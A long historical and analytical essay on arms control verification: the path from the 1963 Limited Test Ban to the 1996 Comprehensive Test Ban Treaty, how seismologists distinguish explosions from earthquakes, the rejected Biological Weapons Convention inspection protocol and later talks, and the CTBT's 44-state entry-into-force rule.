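| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections still necessary | None |

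A speech in the 1973 Congressional Record summed up the dispute as seven on-site inspections a year against three. That is roughly correct for the spring of 1963, though Khrushchev had offered "2-3". He believed he was accepting an American proposal, because his deputy foreign minister had reported that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, would settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already a cut from twelve to twenty.

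Dean (1963) insisted in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that there could be no misunderstanding. He was defending himself months later, though the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that his aide confirmed his figures. It also notes that no interpreter was present. By Dean's account, he decided to say what "small" meant only after his Soviet counterpart reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections.

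Dean also explained that the American figures were based on roughly one inspection for every five tremors Washington could not identify, so 60 such events meant 12 inspections and 100 meant 20. In February 1963, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the head of the US arms control agency expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year and thought that other American information might explain as many as half of them. If it did, Dean's ratio would give four or five inspections, within one or two of the Soviet figure, though the United States never offered so few. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a total ban in 1963.

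### The tests that everyone could see

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators in Moscow turned to a draft that covered only the tests other countries could detect from outside. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three powers signed on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no inspectors or control posts, since each party could rely on its own instruments.

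In the text held by the US National Archives, the preamble adds that the parties seek an end to all test explosions "for all time" and are "determined to continue negotiations to this end". This was a deferred pledge in its weakest form, made in a preamble and without a date, a forum or a definition of adequate detection.

The pledge also came with no interim restraint on underground tests. The moratorium of 1958 had ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had clearly been preparing for some time. After that, Washington refused to join any halt it could not verify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, also made their support for the 1963 treaty in the Senate conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions,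 about one a week.

### How seismologists tell a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of the earth's crust slide past each other. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, explain how this difference shows up in the seismic waves that reach distant stations. An explosion mainly produces compression waves, called P waves, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. An earthquake mainly produces slower shear waves. A shallow earthquake is also much better than an explosion at producing surface waves, which spread along the outside of the planet.

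Analysts first work out an event's location and depth from the times its seismic waves arrive at several stations. More than 90% of earthquakes occur under the sea or at least 30 kilometres deep, whereas the deepest nuclear explosions had been about two kilometres down. Sykes and Evernden estimated that ruling out such earthquakes left about 100 events a year above magnitude 3.3 in and around the Soviet Union.

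For those, the analyst can compare the P waves with the surface waves. When an earthquake and an explosion produce P waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. An American test in the Aleutian Islands, for example, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same P waves would have registered about 6.1. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times larger.

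Seismologists developed this comparison just too late for the negotiators of 1963, who had relied mainly on the first movement of the ground. An explosion should push the ground up at every station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some of them, but background noise often hides the first movement. Another rule was that explosions never produce Love waves, a type of surface wave, but several Nevada tests did, because they released stress already stored in the rock. Sykes and Evernden think the world might have had a total ban in 1963 if seismologists had understood all this by then, but that is probably too hopeful, given the doubts in the Senate.

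Small explosions are harder to identify. As an explosion gets smaller, its surface waves tend to disappear into the ground's background noise first, which leaves the analyst with nothing to compare the P waves against. The analyst also has to rule out many more earthquakes of similar size. Signal strength also depends on the rock or soil around the explosion. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and about 4.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A test in loose soil can produce a signal only a seventh as strong as one in the volcanic rock where the Americans usually tested.

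A cheat could test a small bomb in a large cavern. If the cavern cut the apparent yield tenfold, a one-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would still register at about magnitude 3.7. The designers of a seismic network proposed in 1994 expected it to detect events down to between magnitude 3 and 3.5 in much of Eurasia. Digging such a cavern in secret would also be difficult. In 1962 the United States planned one for an experiment of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

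Detection therefore gets gradually worse as explosions get smaller, and each government has to decide how small a secret test it can safely ignore.

### The condition moves

In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that three inspections a year would now give the same assurance as seven would have in 1963, according to the agency's formerly secret history (1968). Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year and then withdrawn the offer. The agency's director had already asked his colleagues whether to accept that number if Moscow offered it again, but in 1966 Soviet diplomats said they could not renew the offer.

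Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs' objections to a ban changed. In December 1964 they did not oppose a "truly effective" ban, and asked only that new methods of detection be "in being and proven" before the United States relied on them. In August 1965 they argued that a few inspections would help little, since a test had to be noticed before anyone could ask to inspect it. By January 1966 they held that a total ban would harm national security. They also opposed a treaty that would have allowed small tests, partly because they wanted larger tests to develop anti-missile defences and missiles with several warheads.

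That June they complained that the modest treaty offered no "absolute assurance" against cheating, though the arms control agency had just estimated that only about one earthquake a year above the proposed limit would remain unidentified.

The American government was divided. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, still favoured a total ban, and President Johnson publicly reaffirmed his support for one in 1966 without changing its position on inspections. Soviet diplomats said privately that if Washington would not risk one or two hidden tests, it did not want a ban. This was a fair criticism, though the Soviet government now refused inspections of any kind.

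The next agreements had little to do with detection. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet side had wanted a total ban. Burr (2010) writes in *Government Officials Since Eisenhower Have Seen Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban as Vital* that Nixon wanted something to sign at the summit and that negotiators put the treaty together in a hurry. In 1966 American officials had been prepared to do without inspections at a seismic magnitude of 4.75. The 1974 limit was about sixty times the yield that would produce that magnitude at the Soviet site. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

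The 1974 treaty also committed the parties to keep negotiating an end to all underground tests, which moved the pledge from a preamble into the main text. But neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, partly because the United States doubted it could measure Soviet yields accurately. By the formulas above, an analyst who applied the Nevada relationship to a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have estimated more than 450 kilotons. Washington accused Moscow of probable violations in the 1980s, and differences in the rock accounted for much of the dispute.

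Jimmy Carter reopened talks on a total test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. In two important concessions, Moscow stopped insisting on an exemption for peaceful explosions and accepted the possibility of on-site inspection, according to United Nations records of a report by the three governments.

The main objection in Washington then changed again. The nuclear weapons laboratories said that without testing they could not be sure that ageing warheads would still work. At a White House meeting in May 1978, General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, opposed a ban because of both weak verification and doubts about the warheads. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department argued that experiments of three to five kilotons would solve the reliability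 problem, and they wanted the treaty to allow them. Carter gave up on a permanent treaty and proposed one that would last five years. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, commented that the emphasis had changed from whether others would comply to whether American warheads were reliable.

Better seismology could not meet the new condition, because that condition concerned the United States' own weapons. The talks lapsed in 1980. The Acronym Institute attributes their collapse to changes of government in the United States and Britain, though relations with Moscow had also worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not resume the talks, again giving verification rather than warheads as the main reason. Three months later Sykes and Evernden wrote that a feasible network could soon detect a secret programme of tests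 as small as one kiloton, and that "the issues to be resolved are political".

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists installed the first instruments that summer, although Soviet negotiators had for decades treated foreign inspectors as likely spies.

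The stations weakened the argument that Moscow would never permit serious monitoring, but they did not change American policy. By then the Reagan administration described a total ban as a long-term goal that had to wait until the United States no longer depended on nuclear weapons to deter attack. That comes close to a refusal, since a government that no longer depended on nuclear weapons would hardly need to test them.

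The two governments did cooperate on the older treaties. In August 1988 Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The joint experiment helped the two sides agree on new inspection rules in 1990, after which the treaties of 1974 and 1976 took effect. It also showed that each side would let the other onto its test site. But it dealt with measuring very large explosions, so it did little to settle whether anyone could detect a small one.

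### From moratorium to treaty, 1990 to 1996

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and a year later Gorbachev announced a moratorium, which Russia continued. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

In the autumn of 1992 the US Congress used an energy spending bill to stop American tests for nine months. After that the bill allowed no more than 15 tests, mainly to improve the safety of warheads, and none after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked these limits, but the bill also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it a month before the presidential election. Britain tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests as well.

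Before the new law, a total ban would have ended a testing programme that the United States wanted to keep. Under the law, American testing was due to end anyway, and a treaty would make other countries stop too. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium, giving up the 15 tests for the time being. He kept it in place even after China tested that October.

Clinton still had to address the laboratories' concern. His administration funded a programme to examine ageing warheads, remake worn parts and study weapon physics with computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that the country could have high confidence in its existing warheads without testing and that very small tests would add little. Clinton also said he would be prepared to consider withdrawing from the treaty if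 officials could no longer certify a type of warhead essential to the deterrent. Money and a withdrawal clause could therefore largely meet a concern that the laboratories' directors had presented to Carter as a reason to keep testing.

By then the Conference on Disarmament was already negotiating a total ban. The General Assembly had unanimously supported a mandate for the talks in December 1993, and they started in January 1994. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before the NPT conference of April and May 1995, but some of the nuclear powers made sure he could not.

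That conference gave the states without nuclear weapons unusual leverage. The NPT had been in force for 25 years, and its terms required the parties to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a limited time. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension and got one on 11 May 1995. In the same package of decisions, the parties promised to complete a test ban "no later than 1996".

The extension was legally binding and took effect at once, but the test ban promise given in exchange was only politically binding. China tested a weapon within days of the decision, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. But unlike the preamble of 1963, the promise included a date that anyone could check. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account by the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, says that the talks made serious progress only after the extension.

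One obstacle was deciding what counted as a test. The nuclear powers had wanted to keep some small experiments, but their proposed limits ranged from a few pounds of explosive energy to hundreds of tons. A limit that one government would accept was too low to be useful to another. In August 1995 France, under criticism for its Pacific tests, came out in favour of banning every nuclear explosion, however small. Clinton did the same a day later. Britain and Russia followed, and China eventually dropped its demand to keep peaceful explosions. This complete ban, known as zero yield, meant they no longer had to agree on a limit.

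The negotiators also had to settle who could order an inspection, which the experts of 1958 had left open. Under the final text, any party could request one, and it would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approved. China had wanted a higher threshold. No single state had a veto, and the parties did not need to agree on an annual quota.

### India's objection and the move to New York

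In the summer of 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, presented a final draft. India, which had called for an end to nuclear tests as early as 1954, refused to accept it. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, an example of linkage. It complained that the draft left them free to improve their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. It also objected to being one of the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

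India's complaint about laboratory experiments had some merit, since those experiments had reassured the American laboratories. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and a ban would have taken away its option to test again. The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so India's objection was enough to stop it from adopting the treaty in August. India also blocked the Conference from formally sending the text to the General Assembly.

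Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Two weeks later Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

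### Did better detection produce the treaty?

The scope of the 1963 treaty is the best evidence that detection mattered. Governments banned the tests they could monitor from outside and left out the ones they could not, although Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev had all said they wanted a complete ban. Verification also mattered at home, because a president who wanted a treaty had to persuade a sceptical Senate. Thirty years later, detection no longer stopped the negotiators, because they had a proven way to tell explosions from earthquakes and Moscow had accepted foreign instruments and inspectors. The nuclear powers would probably not have agreed to a permanent ban in 1996 if they had still had only the seismology of 1958.

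The timing supports the view that detection had become an excuse. The treaty came more than 25 years after seismology improved, and in the meantime American opponents changed their argument from inspections to the need to test new weapons and then old warheads. Nixon's 150-kiloton limit is also hard to explain if detection was the real obstacle, because he could have set a far lower limit and still monitored it.

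The zero-yield decision extended the ban to explosions too small for any network to detect reliably, such as one equal to a few pounds of TNT. Even *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by a supporter of the treaty, the Arms Control Association, acknowledges that very small nuclear experiments at the old test sites might go undetected. Governments could not have accepted such a ban if they had still required the "absolute assurance" of 1966.

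A defender of the verification condition can answer that detection only had to catch tests large enough to matter. The US arms control agency argued in 1965 that any undetected tests would be "small and unlikely to have a significant impact" on the strategic balance. This standard explains why the nuclear powers could accept a zero-yield ban, but it was met, or close to it, decades before 1996, so the delay needs another explanation.

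The ability to detect tests explains which ones states banned in 1963 better than it explains when they banned the rest. The American law of 1992 and the NPT deadline explain the timing more directly, and both came after the end of the Cold War had reduced demand for new warheads. Better seismology still helped the treaty in the 1990s, because it left opponents to argue mainly about warhead reliability, which the Clinton administration had a plan to address.

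## Checking a ban on biological weapons: the protocol that was rejected

Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons before agreeing how to check compliance, whereas they refused to ban all nuclear tests until they could detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and has bound its parties ever since, but no inspectors enforce it. In the 1990s the parties tried to add inspections through a second treaty, the protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. In December 2026 the parties were still negotiating how to handle verification.

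### A ban without inspectors

Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The final treaty left this out. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Governments accepted such a weak arrangement partly because they did not value biological weapons highly. They expected to lose little if a rival cheated, so they had less need of inspectors. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and often die in sunlight. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before the treaty existed, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

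The Soviet Union did cheat on the ban. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four of its sites. They saw equipment that looked far too large for defensive research, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

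### Why biology is hard to inspect

The convention bans holding germs "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so an inspector has to determine what the anthrax is for.

Inspectors can seldom tell from the equipment whether a site is making weapons. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow bacteria for vaccines, can grow anthrax just as well.

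Measuring quantities doesn't help inspectors much either. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become about a million in ten hours, as long as it has food. A government can keep a few vials in a freezer and produce the weapon only when it wants it, so there may be no stockpile to find. Steam or bleach will kill a culture in a tank within hours. Anthrax bacteria on a wall may prove little in a region where cattle catch the disease.

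Companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. A biotechnology plant's most valuable asset may be the strain of microbe it uses, and an inspector could carry a sample of it away on a swab.

### The experts' 21 measures

At their third review conference, which ran from 9 to 27 September 1991 according to its *Final Document* (1992), the convention's members decided to find out whether verification was feasible. They set up a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX, under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its job was to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", which excluded the question of whether governments would accept them.

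The group met four times in 1992 and 1993. It identified 21 measures, according to VEREX's *Report* (1993). On its first list, inspectors could carry out twelve of these without entering a site, such as satellite surveillance, reading scientific publications, tracking exports and collecting declarations from governments. The other nine required access, and included interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and instruments left running inside a plant. The experts judged each measure by the information it would provide, how well it could tell banned from permitted work, its cost, and its effect on research and commercial secrets.

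The experts agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was making biological weapons. Some measures were "inherently not capable by themselves of differentiating between prohibited and permitted activities". Combinations could do better because each measure might cover a gap in another. However, the experts tried out only five combinations and warned that some weaknesses would remain. They also said that many measures needed an agreed list of dangerous agents, which would be difficult to draw up.

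Two trial inspections provided a little evidence about the risk to commercial secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had run one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had run another at a pilot plant for medicines. All three countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised confidential information. The hosts had organised these friendly inspections themselves, so the trials showed that inspectors could do the job without stealing secrets, but gave much less evidence of whether inspectors could detect cheating.

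VEREX had been asked for measures that could determine whether a state was breaking the treaty. It answered that the measures could be "useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence" that states were complying, and that some would strengthen the treaty. This finding could not trigger the next step, because supporters of inspections could read it as proof that inspections would help, while opponents could read it as an admission that they would not work.

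### From a mandate to a draft, 1994 to 2001

A special conference met in September 1994 to consider the report. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) called the conference the first chance to bring political considerations into the discussion. The conference set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to draft proposals "to be included, as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument". Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint the mandate, which also included the phrase "possible verification measures". The mandate was firmer than many others because it named a binding outcome, but "possible" and "as appropriate" left room for a government that wanted neither verification nor a binding instrument.

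The Ad Hoc Group first met in January 1995 and held 24 sessions. It divided the work among diplomats called Friends of the Chair. In 1996, an Iranian led the work on definitions and a Briton the work on compliance (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996). Progress was slow. A 1997 draft article would have required states to declare their relevant activities within 60 days of the protocol taking effect (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). The number 60, the body that would receive the declarations and even the word "verification" were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on.

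Three disputes lasted throughout the negotiations. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, while Western governments feared a list would imply that anything missing from it was allowed. Iran, India, China and others wanted an end to export controls on biological equipment, which they said held back their development. This was a case of linkage, because they sought a concession on trade in return for inspections. The third dispute was over routine visits to laboratories and factories, which the American drug industry opposed. President Clinton had called for an inspection system in 1998, but his negotiators resisted much of what the Europeans proposed.

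On 30 March 2001 Tóth, who now chaired the Ad Hoc Group, did what the German chairman of the chemical weapons talks had done in 1992 and offered a complete text with his own compromises in place of the brackets. It ran to about 200 pages and had four main parts:

- **Declarations.** Each party would report every year on its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and some of its work with listed agents.
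- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit some declared sites, chosen partly at random, with about two weeks' notice. The host would largely decide what they saw.
- **Investigations.** A party could ask for an inquiry into a suspicious outbreak or a suspect facility, including one that nobody had declared. An inquiry at a facility would need a majority vote in an executive council.
- **An organisation.** A permanent body with its own inspectors would run the system, much as one already did for chemical weapons.

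### The American rejection

The Group met in July 2001 to finish the text, and many delegations said they were ready to work from Tóth's draft. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support it. He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk, might weaken export controls, and could not be fixed by changing the text.

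That last point mattered most because it made the American position a refusal. Until then, the position could be seen as a deferred pledge to accept a binding protocol once the protocol's checks were good enough. Now the United States had named no improvement that would satisfy it.

Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the Group worked by consensus. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), from CBW Events, a newsletter that follows the convention's meetings, points out that they could have continued if the Group had been able to decide by vote. The supporters could still have taken the text to the General Assembly, as Australia had done with the test ban five years earlier. They did not, and a protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme would have had limited value.

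The review conference opened in November 2001, the same autumn that letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, accused Iraq, North Korea and other countries of pursuing biological weapons. He proposed national criminal laws and better investigation of suspicious outbreaks instead of a protocol. On the last day, 7 December, the United States asked the conference to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other governments, including close American allies, refused. Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for almost a year rather than let it fail. When it resumed in November 2002, the parties agreed to a series of annual discussions but no negotiations on a protocol.

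The 1994 mandate therefore still exists on paper. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), by a former New Zealand negotiator, refers to the Group's "termination", which is correct in practice because the Group has not met since 2001. But when the parties set up a new group in 2022, they recorded that their decision did not "supersede, supplant or change" the old mandate.

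### Would the protocol have given false confidence?

Mahley in effect argued that a weak inspection system is worse than none. His argument depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

One objection to the protocol is that inspectors cannot recognise a weapons programme. VEREX had come close to concluding that no single measure could identify one. Defenders of the protocol replied that inspectors look for inconsistencies, and cited Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War a UN commission searched the country for banned weapons, and Iraq denied ever having made biological ones. The inspectors found that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which bacteria grow, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme, but it denied putting them into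 weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. Iraq is a good example, but the commission had powers over a defeated country that no state would grant in a treaty, and it still took four years to get these admissions.

Another claim is that inspectors would have visited the wrong places, because a state that was cheating would not declare its weapons laboratory. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, partly to see whether such a plant would attract notice. The protocol would have allowed investigations of undeclared sites. It would also have made failure to declare certain facilities a breach in itself, which is far easier to prove than an intention to make weapons. But an accuser would have needed to know where to look and then to get a majority in the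 council, so the system would have helped most when an intelligence service had already found something.

The argument also assumes that governments would treat a clean report as proof of innocence. The phrase "false confidence" depends on this assumption, which is the weakest part of the case. In Iraq in the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors found nothing wrong at declared sites while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing to give the inspectors wider powers, and no one proposed abolishing the inspections. American intelligence agencies also seem unlikely to have stopped watching a suspect country because a small team had spent two days at a vaccine plant.

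The last claim is that the burden would fall on honest states. Inspectors might learn which diseases a country's vaccines could not stop, or take home a company's secrets. Defenders answered that the host would control access, and cited the trial inspections of the early 1990s. But a host could also use that control to hide a weapon. Tóth's text leaned towards protecting secrets, largely to satisfy the United States, which then complained, accurately, that the checks were too weak.

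Both sides cited the Soviet programme as evidence. Sceptics said it showed that a determined government would sign anything, and that a defector had revealed more than any visit. The specialists who toured Biopreparat in 1991 knew what to look for and still left without an admission. Defenders replied that the Soviet Union had cheated for almost twenty years under a treaty with no inspections, so the lack of a protocol had not protected anyone. They could also point to a successful investigation at Sverdlovsk. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, which ruled out the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat was to blame. If investigators could establish that after 13 years, they would probably have done better in 1979, provided Moscow had let them in.

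The protocol would probably have made cheating somewhat riskier and given governments an agreed way to investigate an outbreak. It would not have verified compliance the way the test ban's seismic network can verify that no one has set off a large bomb. People who compared it with the existing treaty thought it an improvement, but it looked poor to those who measured it against a system that could catch cheats.

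### Why chemical inspections were easier to agree

By 2001 the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for four years and its inspectors were at work. Chemical plants have a dual-use problem too, as George H. W. Bush had told the Geneva conference in 1984, but inspectors can check the quantities of chemicals they handle. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and the convention lists the relevant chemicals and sets quantities above which a plant must declare them. A factory that has bought a chemical that can be turned into nerve agent should be able to account for it. Inspectors can't track biological agents this way, because a culture can grow a millionfold overnight. Several states had also declared chemical stockpiles, so inspectors could watch their destruction, whereas the parties to the biological convention were supposed to have no stockpiles left.

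The political differences were at least as large. The chemical treaty combined the ban with inspections, so a government that rejected inspections also lost the ban on its rivals' weapons. The biological ban was already law, so when the United States rejected the protocol it gave up a way of checking other countries, but they remained legally bound not to make the weapons. American chemical companies had helped to test inspections and supported the chemical treaty, which restricts trade with countries outside it. Drug and biotechnology companies saw risks and few benefits in the protocol. The United States had decided by 1991 that it could do without chemical weapons, but in 2001 it was expanding its biodefence research, much of it secret.

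The technical differences kept Tóth from writing a stronger text, but they do not explain why the negotiations ended, since the measures in his draft were hardly more intrusive than those the United States had accepted for chemical plants. Making the ban binding before agreeing on inspections had removed much of the pressure to accept them later.

### The talks since 2022

The annual discussions that began in 2003 produced no binding measures. The parties set up a new Working Group at the ninth review conference, held from 28 November to 16 December 2022 (Ninth BWC Review Conference, *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference*, 2022). Its mandate, reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), is to work on "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The Group's seven subjects include verification, scientific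 advice, help for poorer countries and funding. The Group works by consensus, and the conference urged it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025".

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the working group, circulated a draft report in October 2025. On verification, the draft recommended setting up another working group to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. The measures were to provide credible evidence of compliance or of cheating without harming any party's national security, intellectual property or economic interests. Negotiators in the 1990s had failed to reconcile those two demands.

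Governments do not agree on what verification means. UNIDIR (2024) asked experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States to define it, and their answers varied. The Russian expert, Anastasia Malygina, distinguished verification from measures that only increase transparency. UNIDIR (2023) warned that evidence of a violation will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, leaving governments to make a political judgement.

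When the Working Group's seventh session closed on 12 December 2025, delegations had agreed on about half of the draft but had not adopted a final report. CBW Events reported that they spent much of the last day reopening old arguments about the body that would oversee cooperation and assistance. The annual meeting of all the parties followed on 15 December and lasted one day instead of three. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the meeting adopted an agenda but reached no consensus on its programme of work or its rules of procedure. It did little more than schedule three more sessions for 2026.

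#### The American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This looked like a change of policy, because the United States had avoided the subject for 24 years. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Very little followed. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the government published no plan and gave the December session of the Working Group no paper on the idea. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and might eventually support verification. He returned to verification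 only at the end, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI.

Some of these uses are plausible. Reading scientific publications was among the measures VEREX examined in 1992, and AI could now do it on a far larger scale than was possible then. But a program can analyse only the information it receives, and the convention does not require anyone to supply any. AI would also not settle the older disputes, since a government that distrusts foreign inspectors is unlikely to accept accusations from foreign software. Fluegel accepts that AI will not solve verification by itself and suggests treating the speech as a political opening, which he thought was already closing by December 2025.

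#### The last sessions

The Working Group met for the ninth time in August 2026. The first day went badly, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegations objected in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in private, and the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification. The Netherlands then led small-group talks on that section. Its compromise used language from the convention's first article to describe the subjects of future verification talks. According to a United Nations transcript, Meyer asked whether everyone could live with it, and nobody objected.

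By the end of that session delegations had accepted 93.5% of the report, at least informally. But they had agreed to each passage only on the assumption that they would agree to the whole, and Meyer had set aside some of the hardest questions, including whether the new bodies must work by consensus. Export controls, which had divided the Ad Hoc Group in the 1990s, remained "deeply contested", according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggested the 1925 ban on using biological weapons as an alternative.

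The tenth session, the last before the Group's mandate expires, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to settle the rest. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The annual meeting the following week was to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which will decide what to do with any recommendations the Group makes. Meyer had suggested in August that the conference put some of the decisions into effect at once instead of leaving them until 2032.

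## Waiting for named states to join: rules on when a treaty takes effect

Diplomats finished the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force. Under Article XIV it takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. This trigger is clear, but any one of the 44 governments can hold up the treaty by not ratifying it.

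### How the 44 states came to be listed

Until 1996, most delegations paid little attention to the clause on when the treaty would take effect. Johnson (2009), who reported on the talks from Geneva, explains in *Unfinished Business* that they expected it to be settled easily at the end, as it had been for the chemical weapons treaty. In the early proposals Johnson lists, Sweden suggested that the treaty take effect once any 40 states had joined, as long as they included the five recognised nuclear powers. Australia and Indonesia preferred any 60 states, and Japan any 30.

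Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to take effect only after all eight states they thought able to test had joined. These were the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that requiring only a set number of states gave "no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered. China did not want India to stay free to develop its weapons. Egypt supported the strict rule because it would cover Israel, and Pakistan supported it because it would cover India. British officials apparently believed that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then hate to be the only one outside the treaty.

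Naming only those eight was awkward because it might seem to recognise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers, so the negotiators looked for a neutral description that would include all eight. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, first tried a list of 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network. The final list consists of states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed as having nuclear power or research reactors.

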